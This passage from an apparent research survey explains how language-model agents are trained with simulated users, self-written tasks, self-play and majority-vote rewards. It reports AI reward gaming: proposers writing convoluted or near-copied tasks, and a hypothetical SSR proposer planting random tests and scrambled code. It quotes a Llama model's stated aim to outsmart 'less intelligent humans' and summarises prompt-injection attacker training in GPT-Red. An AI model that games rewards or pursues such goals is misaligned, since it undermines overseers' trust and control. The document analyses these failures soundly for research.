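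A language model graded each interview. The reward was three times a clinical score between 0 and 1, minus penalties for errors such as inventing facts, recommending an unsafe treatment or missing signs of danger. A further penalty for length began at 30 turns and reached its maximum at 40.

In the main test, 32 psychiatrists played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each patient talked to both the trained and the untrained model without knowing which was which, and 15 other psychiatrists scored the transcripts. The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 scenarios. Its list of possible diagnoses was appropriate in 68.3% of interviews, compared with 33.3% for the untrained model. It recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in 46.7%, up from 26.7%.

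The training therefore carried over to people, but simulation greatly exaggerated the improvement. The table shows the average gain from training divided by the gain's standard deviation across scenarios, so that the different gradings can be compared.

| Patient | Grader | Standardised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrist | Language model | 1.48 |
| Language model | Language model | 2.11 |

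Part of the exaggeration came from the grader, which belonged to the same model family as the model that supplied the reward. The rest came from using simulated patients instead of psychiatrists playing patients. The trained model's interviews had a median of 16 turns with simulated patients and 60 with the psychiatrists, which was well past the length that training had penalised. The psychiatrists may have given up information more slowly, but they also used a different chat interface, and the study can't separate the two effects.

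The simulator also poorly predicted which scenarios the training had helped with. Across scenarios, the gains in simulation had a correlation of only 0.09 with the gains that psychiatrists measured. A developer could have used the simulator to learn that the trained model was better, but not which kinds of patient it still needed to handle better.

No real patients took part, and psychiatrists may act out illnesses in an unusually textbook way. The study compared the trained model only with its untrained version. Training on the grading criteria without simulated conversations might have produced some of the same improvement, since the untrained model usually stopped after eight turns. In a separate set of simulated cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, training reduced failures to escalate urgent cases from 30.5% to 12.9%.

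### Sutton and Javed's objection

Sutton and his cofounder Khurram Javed think that better simulators won't solve the problem. According to Sequoia Capital's summary, their argument against synthetic data is the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every approximation of it needs continual updating. A simulator that stays fixed during training doesn't get these updates, and the longer an agent trains in it, the more chances the agent has to find errors it can exploit for reward.

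*图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports a July 2026 talk in which Sutton criticised the industry for treating world models as low-level physics simulators. Sutton wants agents to have a world model that can answer questions like "If I take this job, will I be happy?", and to learn it from their own actions, observations and rewards. Sutton admitted that the proposed design, OaK, can't be fully built yet.

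Chen and colleagues argue, by contrast, that training needs experience that is varied, informative and correct about causes and effects, but not a perfectly realistic environment. An agent can learn general skills this way and then use a little real experience to correct the remaining errors, as agents trained in DreamGym did with 5,000 real steps.

Suh and colleagues' results suggest that making simulated users more varied helps, but training them on human conversations helps more. In an automatic test on real users' requests, the assistant trained with a basic role-playing user beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Starting from real opening messages and giving the simulated users different personalities raised this to 61%, and training the simulated user on human conversations raised it to 68%. The assistant trained with that last user also did best with a simulated user based on conversations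 from a later period with different chatbots, scoring 82.8 against 76.8 for the runner-up. This is some evidence that a simulator can remain useful as the world changes, though only over a short time.

The evidence so far is against calling synthetic data simply a mistake. Even the psychiatric simulator, which used no real patient data, taught skills that also worked with patients played by humans. But DreamGym and the best simulated user in Suh and colleagues' study learned from records of real behaviour, and such records can't show how people will respond to an agent that behaves in new ways. Sutton and Javed's objection is strongest there, because those responses can be observed only once the agent deals with real people. None of these experiments let an agent keep learning after that point.

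## Models that write their own tasks

An agent needs tasks to attempt in its simulated environment, and it learns little from those that are far too easy or far too hard. To see why, suppose a model trained with GRPO attempts a task eight times and gets a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The table shows the advantage of each attempt, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it.

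| Successes out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none occurred |

When all eight attempts get the same reward, the formula would divide zero by zero. The version in the environment survey by Li and colleagues adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

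If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of eight attempts is mixed (contains both successes and failures) is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This chance is 99% when p is 50%, 57% when p is 10% or 90%, and 8% when p is 1% or 99%. A fixed collection of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem because its opponent improved along with it. Several language-model systems try to get the same effect by training a proposer to write tasks alongside a solver that attempts them.

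### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave both roles to one language model. Its tasks are about short Python programs, and there are three types:

- Predict the output. The solver sees a program and an input.
- Find an input. The solver sees a program and an output, and any input that produces this output is correct.
- Write the program. The solver sees a description and half of a set of inputs and outputs. Its program must also work on the hidden half.

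For the first two types, the proposer writes a program and an input. For the third, it takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description. A code executor runs the program to get the output, so the proposer never supplies it. The executor also rejects programs that crash, use packages that could damage the system, or give different outputs when run twice. It then runs code to check the solver's answers.

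The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that it is 0 when every attempt fails. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, and both roles lose points for malformed output. Training updates their shared weights using a method related to GRPO that compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type.

In one task from the paper, the proposer wrote a program that takes a list of numbers and a target. The program computes the running totals of the list, looks for a total that exceeds an earlier one by the target, and returns the earlier one. The solver was given the program and its output on the proposer's input, which was 1, and had to find an input that produces that output. It first considered the list [1, 2] with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After several more failures, it considered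 [2, −1, 1] with the same target. The totals are 2, 1 and 2, and the third exceeds the second by 1, so the program returns 1. The answer was correct even though it differed from the proposer's input, because the executor confirmed that it produced the required output.

If the solver succeeds at this task in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75. If the solver later succeeds in seven of eight, the reward for the same task falls to 0.125, and a harder task would earn the proposer more.

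The loop started from a single program that returns its input. Zhao and colleagues trained one Llama model and several sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models specialised in code. The table shows the models' scores on standard coding and mathematics tests before and after training.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
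| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

Larger Qwen models gained more, and most of the gain was in mathematics, although every training task was about code. But the largest model started below the middle one in mathematics, so part of its bigger gain may be ability it already had but rarely showed.

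Zhao and colleagues also compared their models with others trained on curated tasks. Their seven-billion-parameter coder model averaged 50.4, ahead of the best of the others at 48.6. But those two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5. Comparing models with the same starting point gives a less clear result:

| Starting model | Curated tasks used | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
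| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None (Absolute Zero) | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22,000 in coding | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (Absolute Zero) | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 in mathematics | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 in mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

With Llama, training on curated mathematics tasks also scored slightly higher, at 20.5 against 19.2 for self-written tasks. The self-written tasks were thus about as good as the curated ones, even though the loop that produced them started from one trivial program.

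The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 39.8 to 46.8. Training only the solver, while prompting the model for tasks, still raised it to 45.4, so training the proposer added only about a fifth of the gain. Removing the past tasks that the proposer normally sees as examples hurt more, lowering the average to 43.8.

During training, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such loops still need human oversight. If the model was writing a task at the time, the sentence partly describes its job, since a proposer gets the highest reward for tasks that the solver usually fails. One sentence is weak evidence of a hostile goal, but the reward would not discourage such reasoning as long as the task was valid.

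### Agents that call tools

To book a trip, an agent has to choose a tool, such as a flight search, and fill in its parameters correctly. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to do this without any existing tasks. The proposer writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct tool call. The proposer and the solver start from the same model, but each has its own copy of the weights.

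Tool-R0 has no executor to work out the right answer. A program checks that the proposer's call uses a tool from the menu, includes every required parameter and takes its values from the request. A call that swapped the departure city and the destination would pass all three checks. The system also removes tasks on which the solver's answers don't consistently match the proposer's. This probably catches some mistakes, but it relies on the model's own judgement.

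Each of the three training rounds starts by training the proposer with GRPO. The proposer then writes 10,000 tasks, and the solver trains on 2,000 of them, ordered from easy to hard. The proposer gets the full difficulty reward for a task when the solver succeeds in 25% to 75% of its eight attempts. Outside that range the reward falls smoothly, and it is zero if all eight attempts fail.

The reported average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on five tests of tool use rose from 24.9% to 47.8%, although the five final scores in the paper average 47.3%. When trained on one of four curated datasets, with 4,000 to 210,000 examples, the same model scored between 43.6% and 46.1%. A version with three billion parameters gained only about five points, whereas in Absolute Zero larger models gained more than smaller ones. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that small models approach their limit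 faster.

They then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 47.8% |
| Difficulty reward with sharp cut-offs | 44.1% |
| No difficulty reward | 43.5% |
| Proposer not trained | 41.7% |
| One set of weights for both roles | 30.4% |

Sharing weights reduced the gain by 17.4 points, or about three quarters. Acikgoz and colleagues explain that the proposer has to explore many kinds of request while the solver has to be precise, so the two rewards push shared weights in conflicting directions. In Go, both players need the same skill, so one network can play both sides. Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that separate weights are essential for open-ended tasks of this kind. That conclusion seems too strong, because Absolute Zero shares weights and works well. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may have too little capacity for both roles.

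### Planting bugs and repairing them

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends training on self-generated tasks to real software. In its method, SSR, a single model with 32 billion parameters plants bugs in existing programs and then repairs them. The model receives a program's source code in a sandbox where it can run the code, but no bug reports or testing instructions.

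As the proposer, the model explores the code, works out how to run the program's tests and introduces a bug that makes some of them fail. It then deletes or weakens some of those tests to hide the bug. An automatic check confirms that the tests passed before the change, that enough of them fail after it, and that every changed file contributes to the failure.

As the solver, the model gets the damaged program and the reverse of the test changes, which shows what the repaired code must do. It can run commands and edit files until it submits a repair. The system restores the original tests before judging the repair, so the solver can't pass by editing them. The reward is +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. A failed repair leaves the program broken in a new way, and the system reuses some of these broken programs as further tasks.

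The model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a version trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests in the same software. The test problems were written in ordinary English, which SSR's training tasks never used, so the skill carried over to a different kind of request.

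SSR still depends heavily on human work, because people wrote the software and most of its tests. Its results also depend on how the prompt tells the model to make bugs. A plain request for bugs produced trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and gave the worst results. Telling the model to remove large pieces of code worked better. The best version also undid past changes to the software, which produced more realistic bugs.

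Continuing to write new bugs also improved the solver, which did worse when trained only on bugs saved from earlier runs than when trained in the full loop. But rewarding the proposer according to the solver's success rate worked about as well as rewarding it for any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that the success rate, a single noisy number per bug, gives the proposer too little information about what made the bug hard.

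### Does the proposer replace Go's opponent?

In self-play, a matched opponent keeps the difficulty right, and a model that writes its own tasks can do the same to some extent. In *RSIMed* (2026), a training loop for medical models, the model's own tasks gave mixed results in 22% of multiple-choice groups and 36% of short-answer groups. Tasks written by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, gave mixed results in only 11% and 22% of those groups, respectively.

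The match is far from perfect. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports that its solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of valid tasks and had mixed results on only 32.3%. One remedy is to give failed attempts partial credit, so that their rewards can differ. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) does this for long agent tasks by having the proposer divide each task into subtasks that a program can check separately.

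The only way to beat a strong Go player is to play better Go, so an opponent trying to win always tests the skill that training is meant to improve. A model that writes tasks, however, can make them hard in ways that have nothing to do with the skill being trained.

Wei and colleagues describe an extreme case in which SSR's proposer would receive its maximum average reward forever while the solver learned nothing. With groups of eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is highest when the solver succeeds roughly 20% to 25% of the time. The proposer could guarantee this rate by planting a test that passes at random with that probability, then scrambling the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find the cause. A rule against random tests wouldn't help, because the test could compute its result from the text of the repaired code. The same repair would then always get the same result,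 but the solver still couldn't predict it.

A proposer could also get stuck on one kind of task. If the solver often fails at long multiplication, the proposer can keep adding digits as the solver improves and never generate any other kind of task. Wei and colleagues conclude that designers should not want optimal play in this game, though they would in Go. They recommend basing tasks on large amounts of varied real data and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions.

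### Hard tasks that teach nothing

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw a proposer go wrong in this way. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems in the formal language Lean. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related but easier one. Lean checked every proof automatically, so the solver could not earn a reward for a wrong one.

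When the proposer was rewarded only according to the solver's success rate, the theorems it wrote became long and convoluted. More than 80% ended in a string of alternatives ("A or B or C"), compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of them, so it had more training data than before, but it proved fewer of the original theorems.

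The remedy is a third role, the Guide, played by a fixed copy of the starting model. It scores each new theorem on how closely it relates to the unsolved one and how simply it is stated, and the proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward. The Guide kept the theorems close to the originals in length and form. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The 1.6-point difference is small, given that the estimates can vary by about 1.1 points.

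The unsolved theorems seem to matter more than the Guide. Without the Guide or any unsolved theorems in the proposer's input, the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems, while the full method's estimated final result was 7% higher. The original theorems came mostly from existing mathematics problems, and the team wrote the Guide's instructions after noting flaws in generated theorems. People therefore helped direct the training, even though no one labelled the new theorems.

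Training the proposer was still worthwhile, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that a fixed proposer wrote, and the supply of useful tasks shrank. The solver's training method also mattered. A method similar to GRPO made the solver give nearly the same answer every time, so its success rate on most tasks moved to 0 or 1 and the proposer no longer earned rewards it could learn from.

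*CompassPlay* (2026) tests whether difficulty is the right thing to reward. It compares each task's gradient, the direction in which learning the task's solution would move the solver's parameters, with the average gradient for 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Tasks still qualify only if the solver sometimes solves them and sometimes fails.

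The experiment used Absolute Zero's coding tasks and changed only the proposer's reward:

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the solver trains | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Similarity to the reference problems | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Rewarding the proposer for difficulty helped a little in coding and not at all in mathematics, although the version without a proposer reward ran only once. Rewarding similarity did better in both, but the gain in mathematics is uncertain because it was about as large as the differences among the three runs. The method also uses a few human labels again, the solutions to the 32 problems.

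A proposer can exploit this reward too. In a second experiment, which used Lean, the proposer's prompt included a theorem whose proof served as the reference. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems the proposer wrote were near-copies of the one in the prompt, and many differed only in the names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced copying to below 0.5%.

### How varied the tasks are

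Even without a reward to exploit, language models tend to keep writing the same kinds of task. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared mathematics questions and essay feedback written by models with examples written by people. The models' texts were 78% more similar to one another in wording than the people's were, and 51% more similar in meaning. Prompts that asked for variety mostly changed surface features.

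Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured this for proposers in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*. They generated 1,000 tasks under each condition and calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. A thousand copies of one task would score 1, and a collection with equal numbers of copies of twelve completely dissimilar tasks would score 12.

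| Tasks | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no examples | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4, no examples | 12.0 |
| 175 human-written tasks | 20.0 |
| Generated with the human-written dataset as a seed | 29.1 |

The other two models tested without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2, scored even lower. A thousand tasks from the best models were less varied than 175 tasks written by people. Using the human-written set as a seed more than doubled the variety and raised it above that of the set itself, though part of that last difference may come from comparing 1,000 tasks with 175. Showing the model a few of the seeds as examples, or having it rewrite a single one, helped less and kept the variety closer to that of the human-written set.

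Yu and colleagues prompted the models behind these figures but did not train them, and training a proposer on task difficulty does not reward it for writing more varied tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a common measure of a task's value, p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, is highest when the solver succeeds half the time but ignores novelty. A thousand versions of one problem can therefore all get the highest score.

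Designers have therefore added variety by other means. Tool-R0 gives its proposer a subject area, a number of tools and a number of calls for each task, drawn from a user-defined list. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) groups similar questions and gives the proposer a bonus for those in rarely visited groups. The bonus applies only if the question's difficulty is within a set range, so the proposer can't get it with strange but unsolvable questions. But a bonus can only reinforce kinds of question that the proposer sometimes writes, whereas human-written seeds can introduce kinds it would never write by itself.

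## Playing against an opponent

AlphaGo Zero trained only against itself, yet it beat opponents it had never met. This was possible partly because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In Go, the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1.

A strategy's worst case in a zero-sum game is its average result against the opponent who is best at beating it. The minimax strategy is the one with the best worst case. It may choose moves at random, such as playing each of three moves a third of the time. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value v, where one player can guarantee an average of at least v and the other can prevent the first from averaging more.

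If the players swap sides equally often, the advantage of moving first cancels out and the value of the game is 0. A player with a minimax strategy then at least breaks even on average against any opponent, including a human.

In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play has a target that doesn't depend on the opponent, which is a minimax strategy. If training reaches a point where neither copy of the agent could do better by changing its strategy alone (a Nash equilibrium), both copies must be playing minimax strategies.

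### Going round in circles

Self-play may never reach a minimax strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose a program starts by always playing rock, and each new version learns the best reply to the one before. Version 2 always plays paper, version 3 scissors and version 4 rock again. Each new version always beats the one before, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test, but version 301 plays the same way as version 1.

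One remedy, called fictitious play, is to train each version against the average of all earlier ones. The newest version still switches between moves, but the average gets closer to playing each move a third of the time.

### Weak players that beat KataGo

Go has a loop of this kind. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a second program trained to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker started from random parameters and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

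The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another attacker, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

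The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already begun starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's small pattern detectors caused the weakness. The table shows how new or retrained attackers did against the defended programs.

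| Defence | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that had won 81% of games won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 simulations. The attacker that had won 65% won 27% when the defender used 65,536 simulations, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account from the researchers' institute, FAR.AI. Each defence also worked well against attacks the program had already faced, but new attackers kept finding variations on the ring, which people can easily learn to handle.

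Because the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. An opponent with the same blind spots rarely creates the positions that would expose them. KataGo met all five of AlphaGo Zero's conditions, so meeting them does not guarantee a strategy without weaknesses. Tseng's team suggests training against a population of varied opponents, or using methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium, as researchers have done for the board game Stratego.

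### SPIRAL

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used zero-sum games to improve language models' reasoning outside the games. One model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a trading game. Its only reward was the result of each game, scored as +1, 0 or −1.

Moving first can be an advantage, so SPIRAL subtracts from each reward the running average result for the same game and side. If the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest, its average is +0.4. A win then counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. For the second player, a win counts as +1.4 and a loss as −0.6. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

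The team compared self-play with imitating 25,000 games won by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
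| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play did better than imitation every time, but the last two models, which had already had further training, gained little.

Self-play seemed to help partly because the opponent kept changing. When the model instead trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit that opponent's habits. In self-play, it kept winning 51% to 52% of games against the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier. A model that cycled through strategies without getting better overall could produce the same win rates, so the reasoning scores are better evidence of progress.

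Across six different games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, three of them new to the trained model, the model trained by self-play won 59.5% of matches on average, only slightly more than the 57.6% won by an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

Later results make the benefit for reasoning look less certain. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reran SPIRAL's code on Qwen3-4B-Base, and the model's score on AMC-23, a mathematics contest, fell from 50% to 45% after training. SPIRAL had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. However, the contest has only 40 problems, so the drop is two answers. The rerun also seems to have used about 30 GPU-hours, compared with about 200 for the original.

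*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 more zero-sum games. A second model programmed each game independently from the same rules, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions behaved differently. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.5% on 13 tests. Imitating Qwen3-32B's play in these games raised the average to 62.5%, and self-play then raised it to 64.9%. Training instead on the same amount of Qwen3-32B's reasoning about subjects other than games gave 60.8%, so most of the improvement came from the larger model and required neither games nor self-play.

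### Conventions that only copies share

In a zero-sum game, unlike a cooperative one, it doesn't matter which minimax strategy a player has learned, because they all guarantee the value of the game.

Suppose that two players have agreed how to divide some items, and each now fills in a form. A player can list either the items they will take themselves ("mine") or the items the other will take ("yours"). A program checks only that the two forms together account for every item. If both players follow the same convention, the forms fit and each player gets 5 points. Otherwise neither gets anything. (The payoffs are invented.)

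| | Partner lists "mine" | Partner lists "yours" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent lists "mine" | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Agent lists "yours" | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Both ways of matching are Nash equilibria, since neither player gains by switching alone. Two copies that settle on "yours" get full points every time, so their scores don't reveal a problem. But if 95% of people list "mine", either copy would average 0.25 points with people, while an agent that had learned "mine" would average 4.75.

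The convention the copies learn depends on the model's starting point. If the model lists "yours" with probability q, then against a copy "yours" earns an average of 5q and "mine" earns 5(1 − q). Training therefore strengthens whichever convention is already more common. Pretraining on human text probably starts the model near the human convention, but when successful games are rare, a few chance successes can push it toward the other one.

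Minimax doesn't solve this problem. The minimax strategy is to choose by coin toss, which guarantees an average of 2.5 points whatever the partner does, but two players with the same convention get 5. Minimax protects the agent from a partner who is trying to lower its score, which a cooperative partner isn't trying to do.

### One negotiation game with three objectives

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested self-play in a game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, which are worth different numbers of points to each of them. They exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items they want. If the lists don't fit together, both players get nothing. If they do, a player who gets items worth X, while the other gets items worth Y, receives this reward:

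R = X + λY

The game is fully cooperative at λ = 1 and zero-sum at λ = −1. At λ = 0, each player is rewarded only for its own points, but the players still need to reach a deal.

The team used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games against a copy of itself and then trained on the dialogues with above-average scores. Crowdworkers also played 1,175 games with various versions of the model and earned a bonus for every point. The table shows average scores before training and at their highest.

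| Objective | With a copy | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Own points only (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

The skills learned in cooperative self-play carried over to games with people, contrary to the usual worry. But the model had mostly learned to follow the rules and complete a deal. At first, only 6.8% of its games with a copy ended in agreement, while GPT-4 without any training averaged 4.3 and 8.8 points on the two objectives. In the λ = 0 games that ended in a deal with a person, further rounds of training did not raise scores.

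The model also seemed to be adapting to its copy. After ten rounds of cooperative training, it reached agreement in 91% of games with a copy but only 64% with people, and its scores with people had begun to fall. Its cooperative dialogues had also become much longer, and people sometimes failed to read long messages in full. A copy always reads the whole message, so long messages did not cause this problem in training.

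The zero-sum version had the worst results. About 95% of preliminary games with people ended without a deal because the model had learned to list the items the *other* player should get. Two copies of the model could reach agreement this way, but GPT-4 and people took the lists literally.

This failure is consistent with the theory of zero-sum games. Either player can guarantee a reward of 0 by refusing every deal, so the value of the game is 0 and refusing is a minimax strategy. Under this objective, a minimax player therefore doesn't need to learn to make deals. Because few games had positive scores, Liao and colleagues also trained the model on games that ended in a deal worth 0. They think the odd convention spread because there were few successful games to learn from.

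They suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the cooperative model to adapt fully to its copy, or that models pretrained on many people's writing are less prone to adapt this way. Earlier programs that learned the cooperative games Overcooked and Hanabi through self-play, without such pretraining, often played badly with new partners.

More recent studies of language models without self-play training also suggest that a copy of the model is an unusually easy partner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that most of 16 models cooperated with other models no more than with copies of themselves. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people and language-model agents negotiated alliances in a conquest game. People accepted deals without a counteroffer 56.3% of the time, compared with 67.6% for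 the agents, and were significantly less reliable partners.

### Which agent tasks have an opponent

Computer security comes close to a zero-sum game. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacker learns to plant malicious instructions in what a language model reads, while a defender learns to resist them. Defenders trained against a learning attacker were more robust in separate tests than those trained against fixed attackers. But successful attacks on one defender did not always work on others, so a defender that has beaten its own attacker may still be vulnerable to a different one, as KataGo was. The task is also not purely zero-sum, because a defender could resist every attack by ignoring all instructions, but it would then be useless to its users.

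Haggling over a price is zero-sum only while both sides are sure to make a deal. If they can walk away, both may lose.

Treating a patient is mostly cooperative, since doctor and patient usually both want the patient to recover. A minimax doctor would prepare for a patient who chooses every answer to cause a wrong diagnosis, and would order far too many tests. If the doctor agent instead trains with a copy that plays a helpful patient, as AMIE did, the two could develop a private convention, in which the patient might always mention the decisive symptom first and the doctor might learn to ignore the rest. An assistant that trains with a copy playing the user faces the same risk, because the copy may phrase requests in ways that the assistant finds unusually easy to understand. Designers can reduce the risk by training the agent with varied partners that did not learn alongside it, including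 simulated users based on records of how people talk.

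## Rewards when no game result exists

Most tasks for language-model agents have no winner, so the reward has to come from something other than a final score. The substitutes differ in how much of the verdict comes from outside the model:

| Reward | What produces the verdict | What comes from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or executed code | A program with fixed rules | The whole verdict, once someone has posed the task |
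| Known answer | Comparison with a stored answer | The answer, which may be wrong |
| Majority vote | The model's own most frequent answer | Nothing |
| Model judge | A language model's opinion | Whatever its developers put into its training and instructions |

The order of the last two is debatable. A judge trained on human ratings brings in some outside information, while a vote offers "no independent guarantee of correctness" (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). But a judge's verdict depends on the whole answer, so the learner can influence it through length, tone and layout.

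Even an exact checker protects only the reward it computes. In the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, Lean ruled out invalid proofs but didn't stop the proposer from raising its own reward by proposing convoluted theorems.

### What a vote adds

A majority-vote label is the model's own most frequent answer, treated as the correct one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

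10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives a 32% chance that the majority vote is right. Voting reinforces whichever answer the model already favours, and more votes increase the effect. With 25 attempts, the majority is right 85% of the time if the model's accuracy is 60%, but only 15% of the time if its accuracy is 40%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula for this probability, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows if each attempt is independent and more likely right than wrong.

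When a problem has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If a model solves a mathematics problem 40% of the time and its wrong answers are spread over a dozen numbers, the vote will usually produce the right label. But if half of its attempts make the same mistake, the label will usually be that wrong answer.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when a model trains on such labels for a single question, the probability of its most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. This is a case of sharpening, which raises the probability of answers the model could already produce.

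Sharpening can raise test scores a good deal. On ten two-answer questions, a model might be right 60% of the time on seven and 40% of the time on the other three, for an average accuracy of 54%. If training makes it always give the answer it was already more likely to give, its accuracy rises to 70%, but it gets the other three questions wrong every time.
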